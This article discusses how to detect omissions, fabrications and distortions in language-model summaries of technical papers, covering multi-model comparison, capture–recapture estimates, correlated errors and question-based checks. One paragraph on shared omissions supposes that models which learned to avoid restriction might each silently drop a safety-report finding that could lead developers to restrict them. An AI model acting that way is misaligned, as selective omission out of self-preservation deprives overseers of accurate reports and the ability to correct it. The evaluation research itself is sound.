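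In a fair test, people who hadn't seen the form would choose the key facts. Otherwise, the facts might match the form's fields, which would favor the form over a free summary. The test should also include papers with an important fact that fits none of the fields. For example, the bug detector might work by sending a company's code to an outside server. The form above has no field for this, so a model filling in the eight fields might leave it out, whereas a free summary might mention it.

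A final field for "anything else that matters" might help, but the model would have to identify what the other fields had missed. Models are poor at identifying omissions when asked directly, so this field may be the least reliable on the form.

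## Comparing several independent summaries

A model is poor at detecting omissions in its own summary, but another model's summary may include the missing facts. A developer can therefore have several models, or several runs of one model, summarize the same source separately and then compare the results. This doesn't require a list of key facts, because one summary can show what another lacks. But the comparison can't reveal a fact that every summary omits, so it helps only if the summaries omit different facts.

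### How the comparison works

1. Each model summarizes the source without seeing the other summaries.
2. A program splits the summaries into atomic claims.
3. An entailment model groups claims that follow from each other, so that two wordings of the same fact count as one claim.
4. The program lists the claims that only some summaries contain, along with any that conflict.
5. A person or a further automatic check looks up each of these in the source.

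Suppose three models summarize the bug-detector paper:

| Claim | Summary A | Summary B | Summary C | In the paper? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector found 45 of 50 bugs | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The authors planted those bugs themselves | Yes | | Yes | Yes |
| The detector raised false alarms on 40 of 200 clean files | | Yes | | Yes |
| The detector runs in real time | | | Yes | No |
| The authors did not test it on naturally occurring bugs | | | | Yes |

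The false alarms and the claim about speed each appear in only one summary, so comparing the summaries doesn't show which is the key fact and which is the fabrication. Someone has to check the paper to find out. Nobody will check for the missing test on real bugs, because no summary mentions it.

### Majority and union

If nobody checks the differences, a program needs a rule for which claims to keep. A majority rule keeps the claims that appear in more than half of the summaries. In the example, this removes the fabrication but also the claim about false alarms. A union rule keeps every claim that appears in any summary, so it keeps both.

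The invented figures below illustrate the same trade-off for three summaries whose errors are independent. Each summary has a 90% chance of keeping the main result, a 30% chance of keeping a rarely mentioned qualification and a 5% chance of containing one particular fabrication. The last column shows the results after claims are checked against the source, assuming the check accepts 90% of true claims and rejects 90% of fabrications.

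| Chance of appearing in the result | One summary | Majority | Union | Union, then a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main result | 90% | 97.2% | 99.9% | 89.9% |
| Rare qualification | 30% | 21.6% | 65.7% | 59.1% |
| Fabrication | 5% | 0.7% | 14.3% | 1.4% |

A majority vote keeps a claim only if more than half of the summaries include it. A main result that each summary usually includes is therefore more likely to be kept than it would be in a single summary, while a qualification that each usually omits is less likely to be kept. The vote also counts every omission as a vote against the claim, though the model may have left the claim out for lack of space.

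It is better to collect claims with the union rule and then check each one against the source. Real checks can be much stricter than the one in the table, though. In Goo and colleagues' test, GPT-4o accepted only 46% of the supported claims. The union is also longer than any one summary, so under a word limit somebody still has to choose what to cut.

Both rules can fail on distortions. If two of three models write "The detector finds 90% of bugs", a majority vote keeps the overgeneralization and drops the accurate version. This could happen often, since LLaMA 3.3 and ChatGPT-4o both produced generalized conclusions for most of the medical abstracts in Peters and Chin-Yee's study. The union keeps both versions, so the reader can at least see that there is something to check.

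A majority vote can also cause an evaluation to miss omissions. In *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o propose key facts for 150 documents and kept those that at least two of three models approved. The models judged, among other things, whether each fact was useful for summarizing. If two of them undervalued a caveat, it would be left off the list, and no summary would lose points for omitting it.

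### When two models omit the same fact

Suppose two models each omit a limitation 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, both omit it in 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of cases.

Now suppose that in 20% of cases a shared cause makes every model omit the limitation, perhaps because it appears only in a figure that none of them can read. In the other 80%, each model independently omits it 12.5% of the time. Each model's overall rate is still 30%, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. But for n models:

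joint omission rate = 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125ⁿ

| Number of models | All omit it, independent errors | All omit it, shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.25% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.16% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.00% |

Adding a second model removes most of the omissions in the case where models omit points independently, but fewer than a third in the case where they don't. In the latter case, adding more models can never bring the share of points that all of them omit below 20%.

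Testing each model separately doesn't show how much their omissions overlap. On Min and colleagues' English documents, which range from news to medical papers, GPT-4o kept 50.0% of the key facts and Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept 52.7%. If the two models omitted facts independently, their summaries together would contain about 76% of the key facts. If Claude's summaries included every key fact in GPT-4o's, the total would stay at 52.7%.

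### Estimating what every summary missed

Ecologists estimate how many animals they haven't seen by catching, marking and releasing some, then counting how many of a later catch carry a mark. Other fields have adapted this method, known as *capture–recapture*. *Context Engineering* (2026) credits Eick and colleagues with applying it to software inspections, in which two reviewers search separately for defects. *Capture-recapture method for assessing publication bias* describes using it to estimate how many eligible studies the literature search for a systematic review has missed.

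With two lists of limitations, the simplest estimate is:

estimated total = length of first list × length of second list ÷ number of shared items

Suppose one model lists 12 limitations of a paper, another lists 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second model found 8 of the first model's 12, or two thirds. If it also found two thirds of all the limitations, the paper has 15, because 10 is two thirds of 15. The two lists contain 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different limitations, so an estimated one is on neither list. If the lists shared only 4 limitations, the estimated total would be 30, with 18 on at least one list and 12 on neither.

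*Coverage of the national surveillance system for human Salmonella infections, Belgium, 2016-2020* uses Chapman's formula, a slightly different version that also works when the lists have no items in common. Here it gives (13 × 11 ÷ 9) − 1, or 14.9.

Both formulas assume that the lists are independent. Suppose the paper actually has 20 limitations, five of them in figures that neither model can read. The models could still list 12 and 10 of the other 15, with 8 in common. The estimate would again be 15, which suggests that the models together found 93% of the limitations (14 of 15) when they found only 70% (14 of 20). Limitations that neither model can find make the estimate too low because they don't affect the overlap.

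Limitations that are easy for both models to find cause a similar error by increasing the overlap. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018), a paper on software testing by large groups, describes versions of the method that account for differences in how hard bugs are to find or how skilled testers are. But those versions still have to estimate the hard cases from the bugs that testers found.

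Dependence can also push the estimate up. *Bayesian estimation of a cancer population by capture-recapture with individual capture heterogeneity* compared two sources of breast cancer cases that tended to record different patients, which gave an estimate of 958 cases. Pooling these two sources and comparing them with a third gave an estimate of 803. Two summaries could differ in the same way if one prompt was about a paper's methods and the other was about its results.

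Fabricated items inflate the estimated total. If two of the ten items on the second list were invented, the real lists would have 12 and 8 items with 8 in common, and the estimate would fall from 15 to 12, with no more items to find. The total would also be inflated if an entailment model failed to match two wordings of the same limitation.

Experience in other fields suggests treating the result as a rough warning. *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says that software inspections need at least four inspectors for suitable estimates. *Regularization approaches in clinical biostatistics* describes a literature review for which one statistical model estimated 82 missing articles and another 127. For summaries, a small overlap between carefully checked lists is a good reason to keep looking, but a large overlap may only mean that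 the models miss the same things.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of different models' errors. It analyzes answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice among the wrong answers. Among 349 models on the other, the figures were 42% and 13%. Pairs of more accurate models chose the same wrong answer more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different developers.

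Shared errors matter most under a majority rule, because a fabrication can win the vote if two models tend to make up the same thing. A summary can be wrong in far more ways than an answer to a multiple-choice question, so identical fabrications in summaries are probably rarer than identical wrong answers, although this is an inference.

Models may sometimes give the same wrong answer because the test is flawed. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of its models answered incorrectly, and traced some of the shared wrong answers to flawed questions. Similarly, if every summary omits a supposed key fact, the fact may not belong on the list of key facts.

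Kim and colleagues' measure doesn't transfer directly to omission, because there is only one way to leave a fact out. What matters is how often two models omit it together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) has a more suitable measure for wrong answers, which could be adapted like this:

shared omission = facts that both models omit ÷ facts that at least one model omits

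In the example, two models each omit a limitation 30% of the time. Both would omit it 18% of the time if their errors were independent, and 55% of the time with the shared cause.

Kim and colleagues' second experiment is closer to omission, because choosing résumés is a little like choosing facts for a short summary. Twenty models rated résumés against job descriptions, and simulated employers each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When the employers used different models, about 20% got none. Adding models again left many cases that all of them rejected, though some of those applicants may have been unsuitable for the job, so not every shared rejection was an error.

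The most direct evidence on technical text comes from *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025). Thirteen models summarized abstracts of clinical trials, sections of astrophysics and computational linguistics papers, and meeting transcripts in 10 to 200 words. An entailment model checked which atomic claims each summary contained. Five runs of the same model at a temperature of 0.3 mostly selected the same claims, with an alpha of about 0.80 for the trial abstracts and 0.75 for the other texts.

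Different models also selected broadly similar content, and models from the same family did not consistently agree more with one another than with other models. Using a model from another developer may therefore prevent fewer omissions than one would expect. In Kokkas and colleagues' virus study, models from two developers also tended to omit the same points about methods, although their few other errors differed.

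The models often did not select what experts wanted. Three physicians each rated a trial's significant statistical results 5 out of 5 for importance, but the weight of these results in the models' summaries was equivalent to only 2.5. When asked directly, the models rated them 4.0, so naming them in the prompt might help. Only 26% of the abstracts mentioned adverse effects, but the summaries of those abstracts covered them consistently, so rarity alone did not make models drop a topic.

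### Why models might share an omission

Similar training is one possible reason that models make the same mistakes. In Kim and colleagues' larger data set, two models were about 7 percentage points more likely to choose the same wrong answer if they came from the same company, and the same was true if they shared an architecture. Different developers also train on much of the same public text, which might explain some of the similarity between their models, though the study did not test this directly.

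The prompt is another possible cause, and it's easier to change. *ShapE-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to produce several candidate answers, includes a prompt for four distinct summaries of a scientific paper, each covering the challenge, the approach and the outcome. The prompt doesn't mention limitations, so all four summaries could omit them even if they differ in other ways.

A third reason the summaries may share an omission is the source's own emphasis. If the bug-detector paper gives the detection rate in its abstract and the false alarms only in a table near the end, every model gets the same cue that the detection rate matters more. Giving each model a different section might help, but the models could then miss connections between sections.

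Finally, models might share an incentive to leave something out. If people who rate answers during training prefer confident ones, as Peters and Chin-Yee suspect, developers working separately could all teach their models to drop caveats. More worryingly, models that had learned to avoid being restricted could each omit a safety report's finding that might lead developers to restrict them. They could do this without communicating, and adding another model with the same incentive wouldn't help. This case is hypothetical, and Kim and colleagues did not study incentives, prompts or a source's emphasis.

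### What combining summaries has achieved

An early system, SelfCheckGPT (2023), was designed to detect fabrication. It sampled several answers from one model and treated a statement as suspect if the other samples didn't support it. COVERAGE-TRACE adapted it to look for omissions and found that it performed close to chance.

Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured fact coverage in *Multi²*. They used prompts chosen at random from a fixed collection to produce two to six summaries of a group of news articles, then compared three ways of combining them: having a model vote for the best summary, merging the summaries without access to the articles, and merging them with access to the articles.

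GPT-4o extracted facts from a human-written summary and judged how many of them each result contained. The table gives the highest percentage for each method. MultiNews tests general summaries, and OpenASP tests summaries of one aspect of a subject.

| Method | MultiNews, merged by GPT-4o | MultiNews, merged by GPT-4o mini | OpenASP, merged by GPT-4o | OpenASP, merged by GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
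| One summary by GPT-4o | 47.1 | 47.1 | 42.4 | 42.4 |
| Vote for the best summary | 48.3 | 48.3 | 45.0 | 45.0 |
| Merge the summaries alone | 50.9 | 51.7 | 44.7 | 46.4 |
| Merge with the articles in view | 52.7 | 54.6 | 46.5 | 47.8 |

Voting helped least on MultiNews, as expected, because it selects a single summary and can't add facts from the others. Merging the summaries alone raised GPT-4o's score on MultiNews by nearly four points, and also showing it the articles added nearly two more. The second gain may have little to do with comparing summaries, since a model that rereads the articles can add facts that none of the summaries contained.

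The merged summaries were also longer. Because the experiment didn't compare summaries of equal length, we can't tell whether merging worked better than asking for one longer summary. Cao and colleagues also scored overall preference but did not measure factual errors, so the merged summaries may also have contained more fabrications. Adding more summaries didn't always help, and most of the gain came from the first few.

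Their tests also show that an LLM judge's choice between differing summaries can depend on the order in which they are presented. When they swapped the order of two summaries of the same MultiNews articles, GPT-4o's verdict was inconsistent in 56% of cases, nearly always because it favored whichever summary came first. A developer should therefore run such comparisons in both orders, or have the judge check individual claims against the source.

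*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes a system that compares evidence instead of summaries. The system splits one news summary into claims and collects evidence about each from the article, Wikipedia and a web search. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat separately rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly the evidence contradicts the claim. If the average rating is above 0.5, a third model corrects the claim with as few changes as possible.

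On 100 news summaries, 57 of which contained a deliberately introduced error, the average factuality score rose only from 81 to 82 out of 100. For the 57 flawed summaries, it rose from 67 to 69. The system left the accurate summaries unchanged but missed most of the errors. Averaging the judges' ratings lets a high one offset a low one, so ratings of 0.9 and 0.1 lead to no correction.

Three people also rated 50 summaries for factual reliability, and the mean rating rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5, a surprisingly large improvement for a system that left most summaries unchanged. Xie and Ni did not measure fact coverage, and their method can't find omissions because it starts from the summary's own claims.

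The method would need changes before it could check technical summaries. It uses only the first 2,000 characters of the source, which in a paper might cover only the abstract. It also accepts outside evidence, so it could approve "The detector runs in real time" based on a company's website, even if the paper contains nothing about speed.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tackle a different problem, summarizing many film reviews that disagree. A model first records each critic's opinion of seven aspects, such as the plot and the performances. A program then looks for the overall description that conflicts least with the critics' opinions:

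total disagreement = combined distance between the description and each critic's opinions

A language model only turns the result into prose. If the program simply adds up the distances, the method is a majority vote on each aspect. For example, if two of three critics like the plot, "good plot" conflicts with one critic and "bad plot" with two, so the program selects "good plot".

GPT-4.1 rated the summaries from 1 to 10 on how well they covered the main and disputed opinions. For comparison, the researchers had the same models combine the reviews directly with a method called Fusion-of-N.

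| Model | Opinion coverage, combined directly | Opinion coverage, combined by the program |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 |

The program greatly helped the LLaMA models and made almost no difference to the Qwen models. Aghaebe and colleagues also scored how well the reviews supported each summary. LLaMA 3B's score rose from 2.16 to 7.94, while Qwen3 14B's fell from 8.73 to 8.20.

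These coverage scores are a judge's ratings, not a count of key facts. The method also combines different sources, whereas the summaries in the bug-detector example all come from one. Its way of comparing fields would still be useful for technical papers. If each summary became a set of fields and values, a program could compare conflicting values and treat a blank as no opinion, so a majority of blanks would not remove the only mention of the false alarms.

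### Testing the method on scientific papers

In Kokkas and colleagues' study, four models answered the same questions about the same 24 papers, which provides much of what is needed for a test on scientific papers. Researchers could count how many of the experts' points all four models omitted and compare that count with the number expected if the models erred independently.

*Not too long do read* (2025) provides a much larger set of summaries. Five open models each summarized the same 35,621 scientific abstracts, using the length of a human-written summary as a guide. Researchers could list the key facts in a sample of these abstracts and measure how often each pair of models omits the same ones. This would cover only facts in the abstracts, though, and the limitations that models most often omit together may be ones that appear later in a paper.

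To test whether combining summaries helps, researchers would also have to merge them and compare the result with a summary of the same length by the best single model. Otherwise, an improvement might only show that one model was better than the others.

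## Checking a summary with questions

In a question check, a person or a model writes questions about one text, a model answers them from another, and a program compares the answers. The errors it finds depend on which text the questions come from. Because questions written from the paper don't depend on what any summary kept, they can reveal a fact that all the summaries omit, which comparing the summaries with each other can't do.

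### Two directions

Take the bug-detector summary with the invented ending: "The detector found 45 of 50 bugs planted by the authors in Python code and runs in real time." A model could write these questions:

| Question | Written from | Answer in the summary | Answer in the paper | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many bugs did the detector find? | Summary | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 | Match |
| Who planted the bugs? | Summary | The authors | The authors | Match |
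| How fast does it run? | Summary | In real time | None | Fabrication |
| How often did it raise false alarms? | Paper | None | On 40 of 200 clean files | Omission |
| Did the authors test it on naturally occurring bugs? | Paper | None | No | Omission |

Questions written from the summary would not cover false alarms, because the summary doesn't mention them. If a developer deleted the invented ending, the summary would pass every one of these questions with two of the five key facts still missing. Questions written from the paper can miss invented claims instead. None would cover speed, because the paper contains nothing about it.

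Questions built from either the summary or the paper can reveal distortions. If the summary gave the result as 48 of 50, the question "How many bugs did the detector find?" would get different answers from the two texts. But "The detector finds 90% of bugs" is harder to catch with questions built from the summary. The obvious question is what share of bugs the detector finds, and both texts give 90%. The summary doesn't mention where the bugs came from, so a program that builds questions from its words won't produce one about that. The question "Where did the bugs come from?", built from the paper, exposes the problem because the summary doesn't contain the answer. Questions from the paper are therefore needed to catch many overgeneralizations as well as omissions.

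### Early systems

Most early systems generated their questions from the summary. Wang, Cho and Lewis (2020), in *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, introduced QAGS, which generates 20 questions about a summary, answers each one from the summary and again from the source, and averages the word overlap between the paired answers. In one example, a summary of a rugby report said that Kevin Sinfield had scored his first try of the season. When the program used the report to answer who had scored it, the answer was "Joel Moon". On CNN and Daily Mail summaries, QAGS scores had a correlation of 0.55 with human judgments of correctness, compared with 0.30 for the best word-overlap score. On one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, the correlation was only 0.17. QAGS doesn't penalize omission, because a summary that accurately reports any part of the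 source gets full marks.

*FEQA* (Durmus, He and Diab, 2020) also takes its questions from the summary. Its program hides a phrase in a summary sentence, writes a question that the phrase answers, and looks for the answer in the source. One of the paper's examples is the sentence "The world 's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898", which gives the date of her birth as the date of her death. A check for matching words could miss this distortion because the date appears in the article.

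QuestEval combined the two directions. Scialom, Dray and colleagues (2021), in *QuestEval*, calculate:

precision = average overlap between the summary's answers and the source's answers, for questions from the summary

recall = total weight of the source's questions that the summary can answer ÷ total weight of all the source's questions

The weights come from a model that learned which questions human-written news summaries usually answer, so they have the same drawback as OmitEHR's labels. The researchers compared each direction with expert ratings of news summaries. "Consistency" is the share of a summary's facts that match the source, and "relevance" is the balance of important and excess information:

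| Questions written from | Correlation with consistency | Correlation with relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 0.465 | 0.222 |
| Source only | 0.305 | 0.376 |
| Both | 0.420 | 0.392 |

This is the clearest evidence that the two directions measure different things, although relevance is only a rough proxy for fact coverage. It is also a reason to report the two scores separately. QuestEval combines precision and recall into a harmonic mean, so a summary with a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6 scores 0.75, the same as one with the figures reversed, even though the first has omitted facts and the second has probably invented or distorted some.

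Fabbri, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *QAFactEval*, returned to generating questions from the summary alone, because they thought using questions from the source might conflate consistency with relevance. They tested each part of the method on news and improved on earlier question-based scores by an average of 14%. Writing the questions and recognizing unanswerable ones mattered most. One of their test collections had counted omissions as factual errors, and they relabeled those summaries as consistent. That is reasonable for a measure of consistency, but it means a high QAFactEval score doesn't show whether a summary omits anything.

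*Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a method in which a model drafts an answer, writes questions that could expose mistakes in the draft, answers them, and revises the draft where the answers disagree with it. The method was not specific to summaries. If applied to one, it would again start from what the draft contains, so it could remove the claim about speed but would not prompt the model to add the false alarms.

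### LongSumEval

Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LongSumEval*, use questions in both directions and then give the failures back to the summarizer. The evaluation works like this:

1. A language model reads the source and writes 6 to 12 questions about its key information, with answers, in order of importance. The prompt asks for a mix of what, when, where, who, how and why.
2. The model tries to answer them from the summary alone and returns "UNANSWERABLE" where it can't.
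3. It writes 4 to 10 questions from the summary, with the summary's answers.
4. It answers these from the source.
5. A program measures the similarity of each pair of answers from step 4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and changes any similarity of 0.6 or less to 0.

The two scores are:

coverage = source questions the summary can answer ÷ all source questions

consistency = sum of the remaining similarities ÷ number of summary questions

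If the model wrote one question per key fact, the summary with the invented ending would have a coverage of 3/5. With four questions from the summary and similarities of 1, 1, 1 and 0, its consistency would be 0.75.

Like approximate quotation matching, the similarity measure can miss a serious error. If the measure is ROUGE-1, "45 of 50 bugs" and "48 of 50 bugs" share three of their four words, so their similarity is 0.75 and the program treats them as consistent.

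To revise the summary, the model receives the source, the current summary and a list of the unanswered questions, with an instruction to address all of them. If coverage is high enough but consistency isn't, the list instead contains the questions whose answers conflict, along with the source's answers. The cycle repeats until both scores pass a threshold or the program reaches a set number of rounds.

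Nguyen and colleagues tested the scores on seven collections of human-rated summaries, including summaries of scientific papers and 30 patents. The table shows Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. The LongSumEval figures are for a 32-billion-parameter open model, with ROUGE-1 as the similarity measure.

| Text | Coverage, LongSumEval | Coverage, QuestEval | Consistency, LongSumEval | Consistency, QuestEval |
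|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.443 | −0.273 | 0.455 | 0.273 |
| Patents | 0.738 | 0.105 | 0.800 | 0.000 |
| Government reports | 0.515 | −0.364 | 0.121 | −0.182 |
| News | 0.500 | 0.200 | 0.667 | 0.567 |
| Reddit posts | 0.262 | 0.161 | 0.252 | 0.245 |

The newer system does better in every row, but the result for coverage of scientific papers isn't statistically significant. That result also drops from 0.667 to 0.394 when the number of questions rises from 3–6 to 9–15.

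The figures for scientific papers seem to be based on ranking 12 summarizers by their average scores, not on ranking individual summaries, because 12 summarizers form 66 pairs and nearly all the figures are multiples of 1/66. A score that can be used to distinguish good summarizers from bad ones may still be unreliable for checking whether a particular summary left out the false alarms.

### What revision changed

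The same model and similarity measure then scored summaries before and after revision:

| Text | Coverage before → after | Consistency before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific papers | 0.532 → 0.586 | 0.778 → 0.732 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.535 → 0.725 | 0.762 → 0.796 |
| Patents | 0.549 → 0.767 | 0.820 → 0.875 |
| CNN articles | 0.632 → 0.737 | 0.757 → 0.807 |
| Daily Mail articles | 0.644 → 0.701 | 0.785 → 0.786 |

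Coverage rose for every type of text. The paper's headline figure of 84% is the relative gain for patent summaries that started with coverage below 0.60, whose average rose from 0.430 to 0.790.

Consistency fell for scientific papers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model searching a long document for missing facts picks up related material that doesn't belong in the summary. Revision also appears to have hurt summaries that were already good. Scientific summaries that scored below 0.60 before revision averaged 0.604 afterward, while the whole set averaged 0.586. If both figures come from the same run, the summaries that started at 0.60 or higher must have averaged below 0.586 after revision. The researchers recommend revising only low-scoring summaries and correcting consistency before coverage, although their own program addresses coverage first.

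They don't compare the lengths of the summaries before and after revision, so the extra coverage may partly reflect extra words.

### SummQ

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Summarize by Learning to Quiz*, describe SummQ, in which several copies of a language model take different roles. In each round:

1. Summary writers draft a summary, and quiz writers use the same source to write ten multiple-choice, ten true-or-false and ten short-answer questions.
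2. Summary reviewers compare the summary with the source and the quiz, and list factual errors, omissions and repetition. The system keeps any problem that at least two reviewers raise. The reviewers debate the others and vote on them.
3. Quiz reviewers check whether the questions are clear, vary in difficulty and cover the beginning, middle and end of the source.
4. An "examinee" takes the quiz using only the summary.
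5. The writers revise the summary and the quiz in response to the reviews and the failed questions.

The process ends when no agent finds a problem or after three rounds. In the larger version of SummQ, three agents share each role. They draft separately, then vote on whether to use a merged draft or the best single draft.

The researchers tested SummQ on film scripts, books and government reports, using GPT-4o in every role. They also removed the quiz and the examinee to see how much these contributed. The table gives ROUGE-1 scores for film scripts, measured against human-written summaries.

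| Version | One prompt | SummQ without the quiz | SummQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent per role | 25.8 | 34.3 | 39.3 |
| Three agents per role | 25.8 | 39.5 | 41.6 |

The quiz accounts for 5.0 of the 13.5 points gained with one agent per role, but only 2.1 of the 15.8 gained with three. Most of the improvement in the larger version therefore comes from drafting, reviewing and voting. A script costs $0.18 with one prompt, $1.95 with one agent per role and $14.45 with three.

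In a test closer to technical summaries, five PhD students compared summaries of 20 papers on language processing for informativeness, coherence and factuality. They preferred SummQ's summaries to GPT-4o's 88% of the time and to those of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, 82% of the time. But SummQ's summaries were longer, averaging 2,084 words to GPT-4o's 982 and o3's 1,450. After GPT-4o shortened them to 1,573 words, still 60% longer than its own summaries, they won 65% of comparisons with GPT-4o's and 60% with o3's. (The paper's text attributes both pairs of percentages to the shortened summaries, but the first pair evidently belongs to the full-length ones.)

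None of these measures counts omissions, fabrications or distortions separately. ROUGE counts only shared words, and the students gave one overall preference. SummQ may well reduce omission, since its reviewers look for missing facts and its quiz tests for them, but the experiments can't show by how much.

### Blind spots in the quiz

A model that writes both the summary and the questions may leave the false alarms out of both. The summary would then get a perfect score, which would make readers less likely to suspect the omission.

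There is some evidence that this happens. Three people checked 450 of LongSumEval's questions and found that about 92% asked for key information and 98% had an answer in the source. But they judged that only 60% of the question sets covered every key aspect a summary should address.

Wang, Wu and colleagues divided film scripts into five equal parts and traced each quiz question to one of them. In the first round, the questions clustered at the beginning and end, but by the third they were more evenly spread. This suggests that reviewers can correct a bias toward certain parts of a document if someone tells them to look for it. They would find it harder to correct a bias about which kinds of fact matter, because they are copies of the same model.

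SummQ's prompts may add to the problem. The quiz reviewers receive the current summary under the label "Key Information", which could lead them to judge questions by what the summary already contains. Failed questions also go back to the quiz writers, with an instruction to avoid trivial or overly detailed content. A question about false alarms could therefore disappear from the quiz instead of leading to a better summary. The examinee's accuracy rose from round to round, but the quiz changed too, so the rise doesn't prove that the summaries became more complete.

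Writing questions for each part of a source separately can reduce the bias. Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*, had GPT-4o write ten questions for each of ten news articles about the same event. This gave every article equal weight, whereas the summaries GPT-4o wrote from a single prompt favored articles near the start. For a technical paper, a developer could ask for questions about each section and each table, though the benefit is inferred from results on news articles.

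### Questions too vague to expose a change of scope

A summary that says "It finds 90% of bugs" answers the reasonable question "How well did the detector perform?", so the check would count the result as covered even though the summary has dropped every condition on it. Asking "What kind of bugs did the authors use to measure the detection rate?" would expose the omission.

Coverage scores make this worse because they count whether a summary contains an answer without checking that the answer is correct. In QuestEval and LongSumEval, a summary that reported false alarms on 4 of 200 files would get full credit for "How often did it raise false alarms?" even if those numbers were wrong. Scialom and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but chose to measure answerability because word overlap would reject correct answers that use different words, such as "ACL" for "Association for Computational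 Linguistics".

Padmakumar and colleagues avoid it by asking a judge whether the summary answers the question and whether its answer agrees with the article's. On a sample of 100 verdicts, people agreed with GPT-4o 86.4% of the time on the first check and 95.3% on the second. The second check would catch the wrong number of false alarms. It would catch "finds 90% of bugs" only if the expected answer included the bugs' origin and the judge required the summary to include it too.

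Asking more questions may help. When Wang, Cho and Lewis raised the number of questions from 10 to 20, QAGS's correlation with human judgments on CNN and Daily Mail summaries rose from 0.41 to 0.55, and with 50 questions it reached 0.58. But these questions were based on the summary, so adding more doesn't guarantee that any will cover a condition the summary dropped. The studies don't report how often their questions caught changes of scope. Researchers could measure this by removing one qualifier at a time from accurate summaries and counting how often the questions reveal the change.

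### Answers from memory and guesswork

A model that has read a paper in training may answer a question correctly even when the summary doesn't contain the answer, which would hide an omission. A model that answers from memory may also confirm a fabrication. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) warns that without outside data, Chain-of-Verification may validate incorrect responses, especially in specialized fields such as engineering, though it offers this as an argument, not an experimental result. For summaries, the remedy is to give the model the paper when it answers.

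LongSumEval tells the model to answer using only the summary. When people checked the model's answers, 99% of those with content were consistent with the source. This shows that the answers were accurate, but not that the model followed the instruction, because an answer from memory would usually be consistent with the source too.

SummQ is more exposed to correct answers that don't come from the summary. One of its test scripts is *Good Will Hunting*, a film that GPT-4o could probably discuss without any summary. The examinee also has to give a letter for each multiple-choice question and "True" or "False" for each statement, with no option for "the summary doesn't say". Random guessing would get, on average, 2.5 of the ten four-option questions and 5 of the ten true-or-false ones right, which is a quarter of the 30-question quiz. If a summary left out the detector's false-alarm rate, an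 examinee guessing on "True or false: the detector raised false alarms on a fifth of clean files" would therefore be right about half the time, and the omission would go undetected.

Training can help a model recognize unanswerable questions. Scialom and colleagues added training examples that paired questions with unrelated paragraphs, but this raised QuestEval's correlation with consistency ratings only slightly, from 0.425 to 0.437. A simpler control would be to ask the model the questions once without the summary and discard any it answers correctly. This would also remove questions whose answers are easy to guess from their wording.

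### Passing only the quiz

If a model is told which questions its summary failed, the revised summary should do better on those questions. But it may omit as many other facts as before, or drop some to make room for the answers, so the same questions are no longer a good test of the whole summary.

LongSumEval's results can't settle this because the same system wrote the feedback and graded the revisions. It ran at a temperature close to zero, so it would normally generate the same questions from the same source each time. The rise in coverage from 0.535 to 0.725 for biomedical papers probably shows largely that a model can add answers to questions it has seen. Even with this help, the revised summaries left between 23% and 41% of the questions unanswered.

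SummQ's comparison with and without the quiz is slightly better evidence, because ROUGE scores depend on human-written summaries that the quiz writers hadn't seen. The quiz made SummQ's summaries more like the human-written ones, so its effect seems to extend beyond the quiz. But the effect was small in the larger version, and longer summaries could also account for some of it.

Padmakumar and colleagues show how to grade coverage more fairly, although they didn't use a quiz to revise summaries. Their system extracts key points from ten news articles, uses a statistical method to choose points that differ from one another, and has a model rewrite the selection as a summary. Compared with a single prompt, this raised the share of questions answered correctly from 33% to 47% for GPT-3.5, from 24% to 37% for Llama 3.1 70B and from 55% to 58% for GPT-4o. The summarizer never saw the questions,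 and the summaries did not differ significantly in length for these three models, so neither a leaked quiz nor length can explain the gains.

The same approach could test revision. A researcher would write 20 questions about a paper, give the summarizer only the failed ones from a random ten, and grade the revision on the other ten. Suppose the first draft contains the answers to five questions in each half. If the revision contains nine answers from the first half and five from the second, the feedback has improved the summary only on the half it came from. If the counts are nine and seven, some of the improvement extends to questions the summarizer wasn't given. Comparing this with a second revision of the same length, made without any questions as feedback, would show whether the questions caused the improvement.

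### Questions the reader writes first

A reader can avoid several of these problems by writing the questions before seeing the summary. The programmers choosing a bug detector might write:

- How often does it raise false alarms?
- What kind of bugs did the authors test it on?
- How does it compare with other detectors?
- Does it send our code to an outside server?

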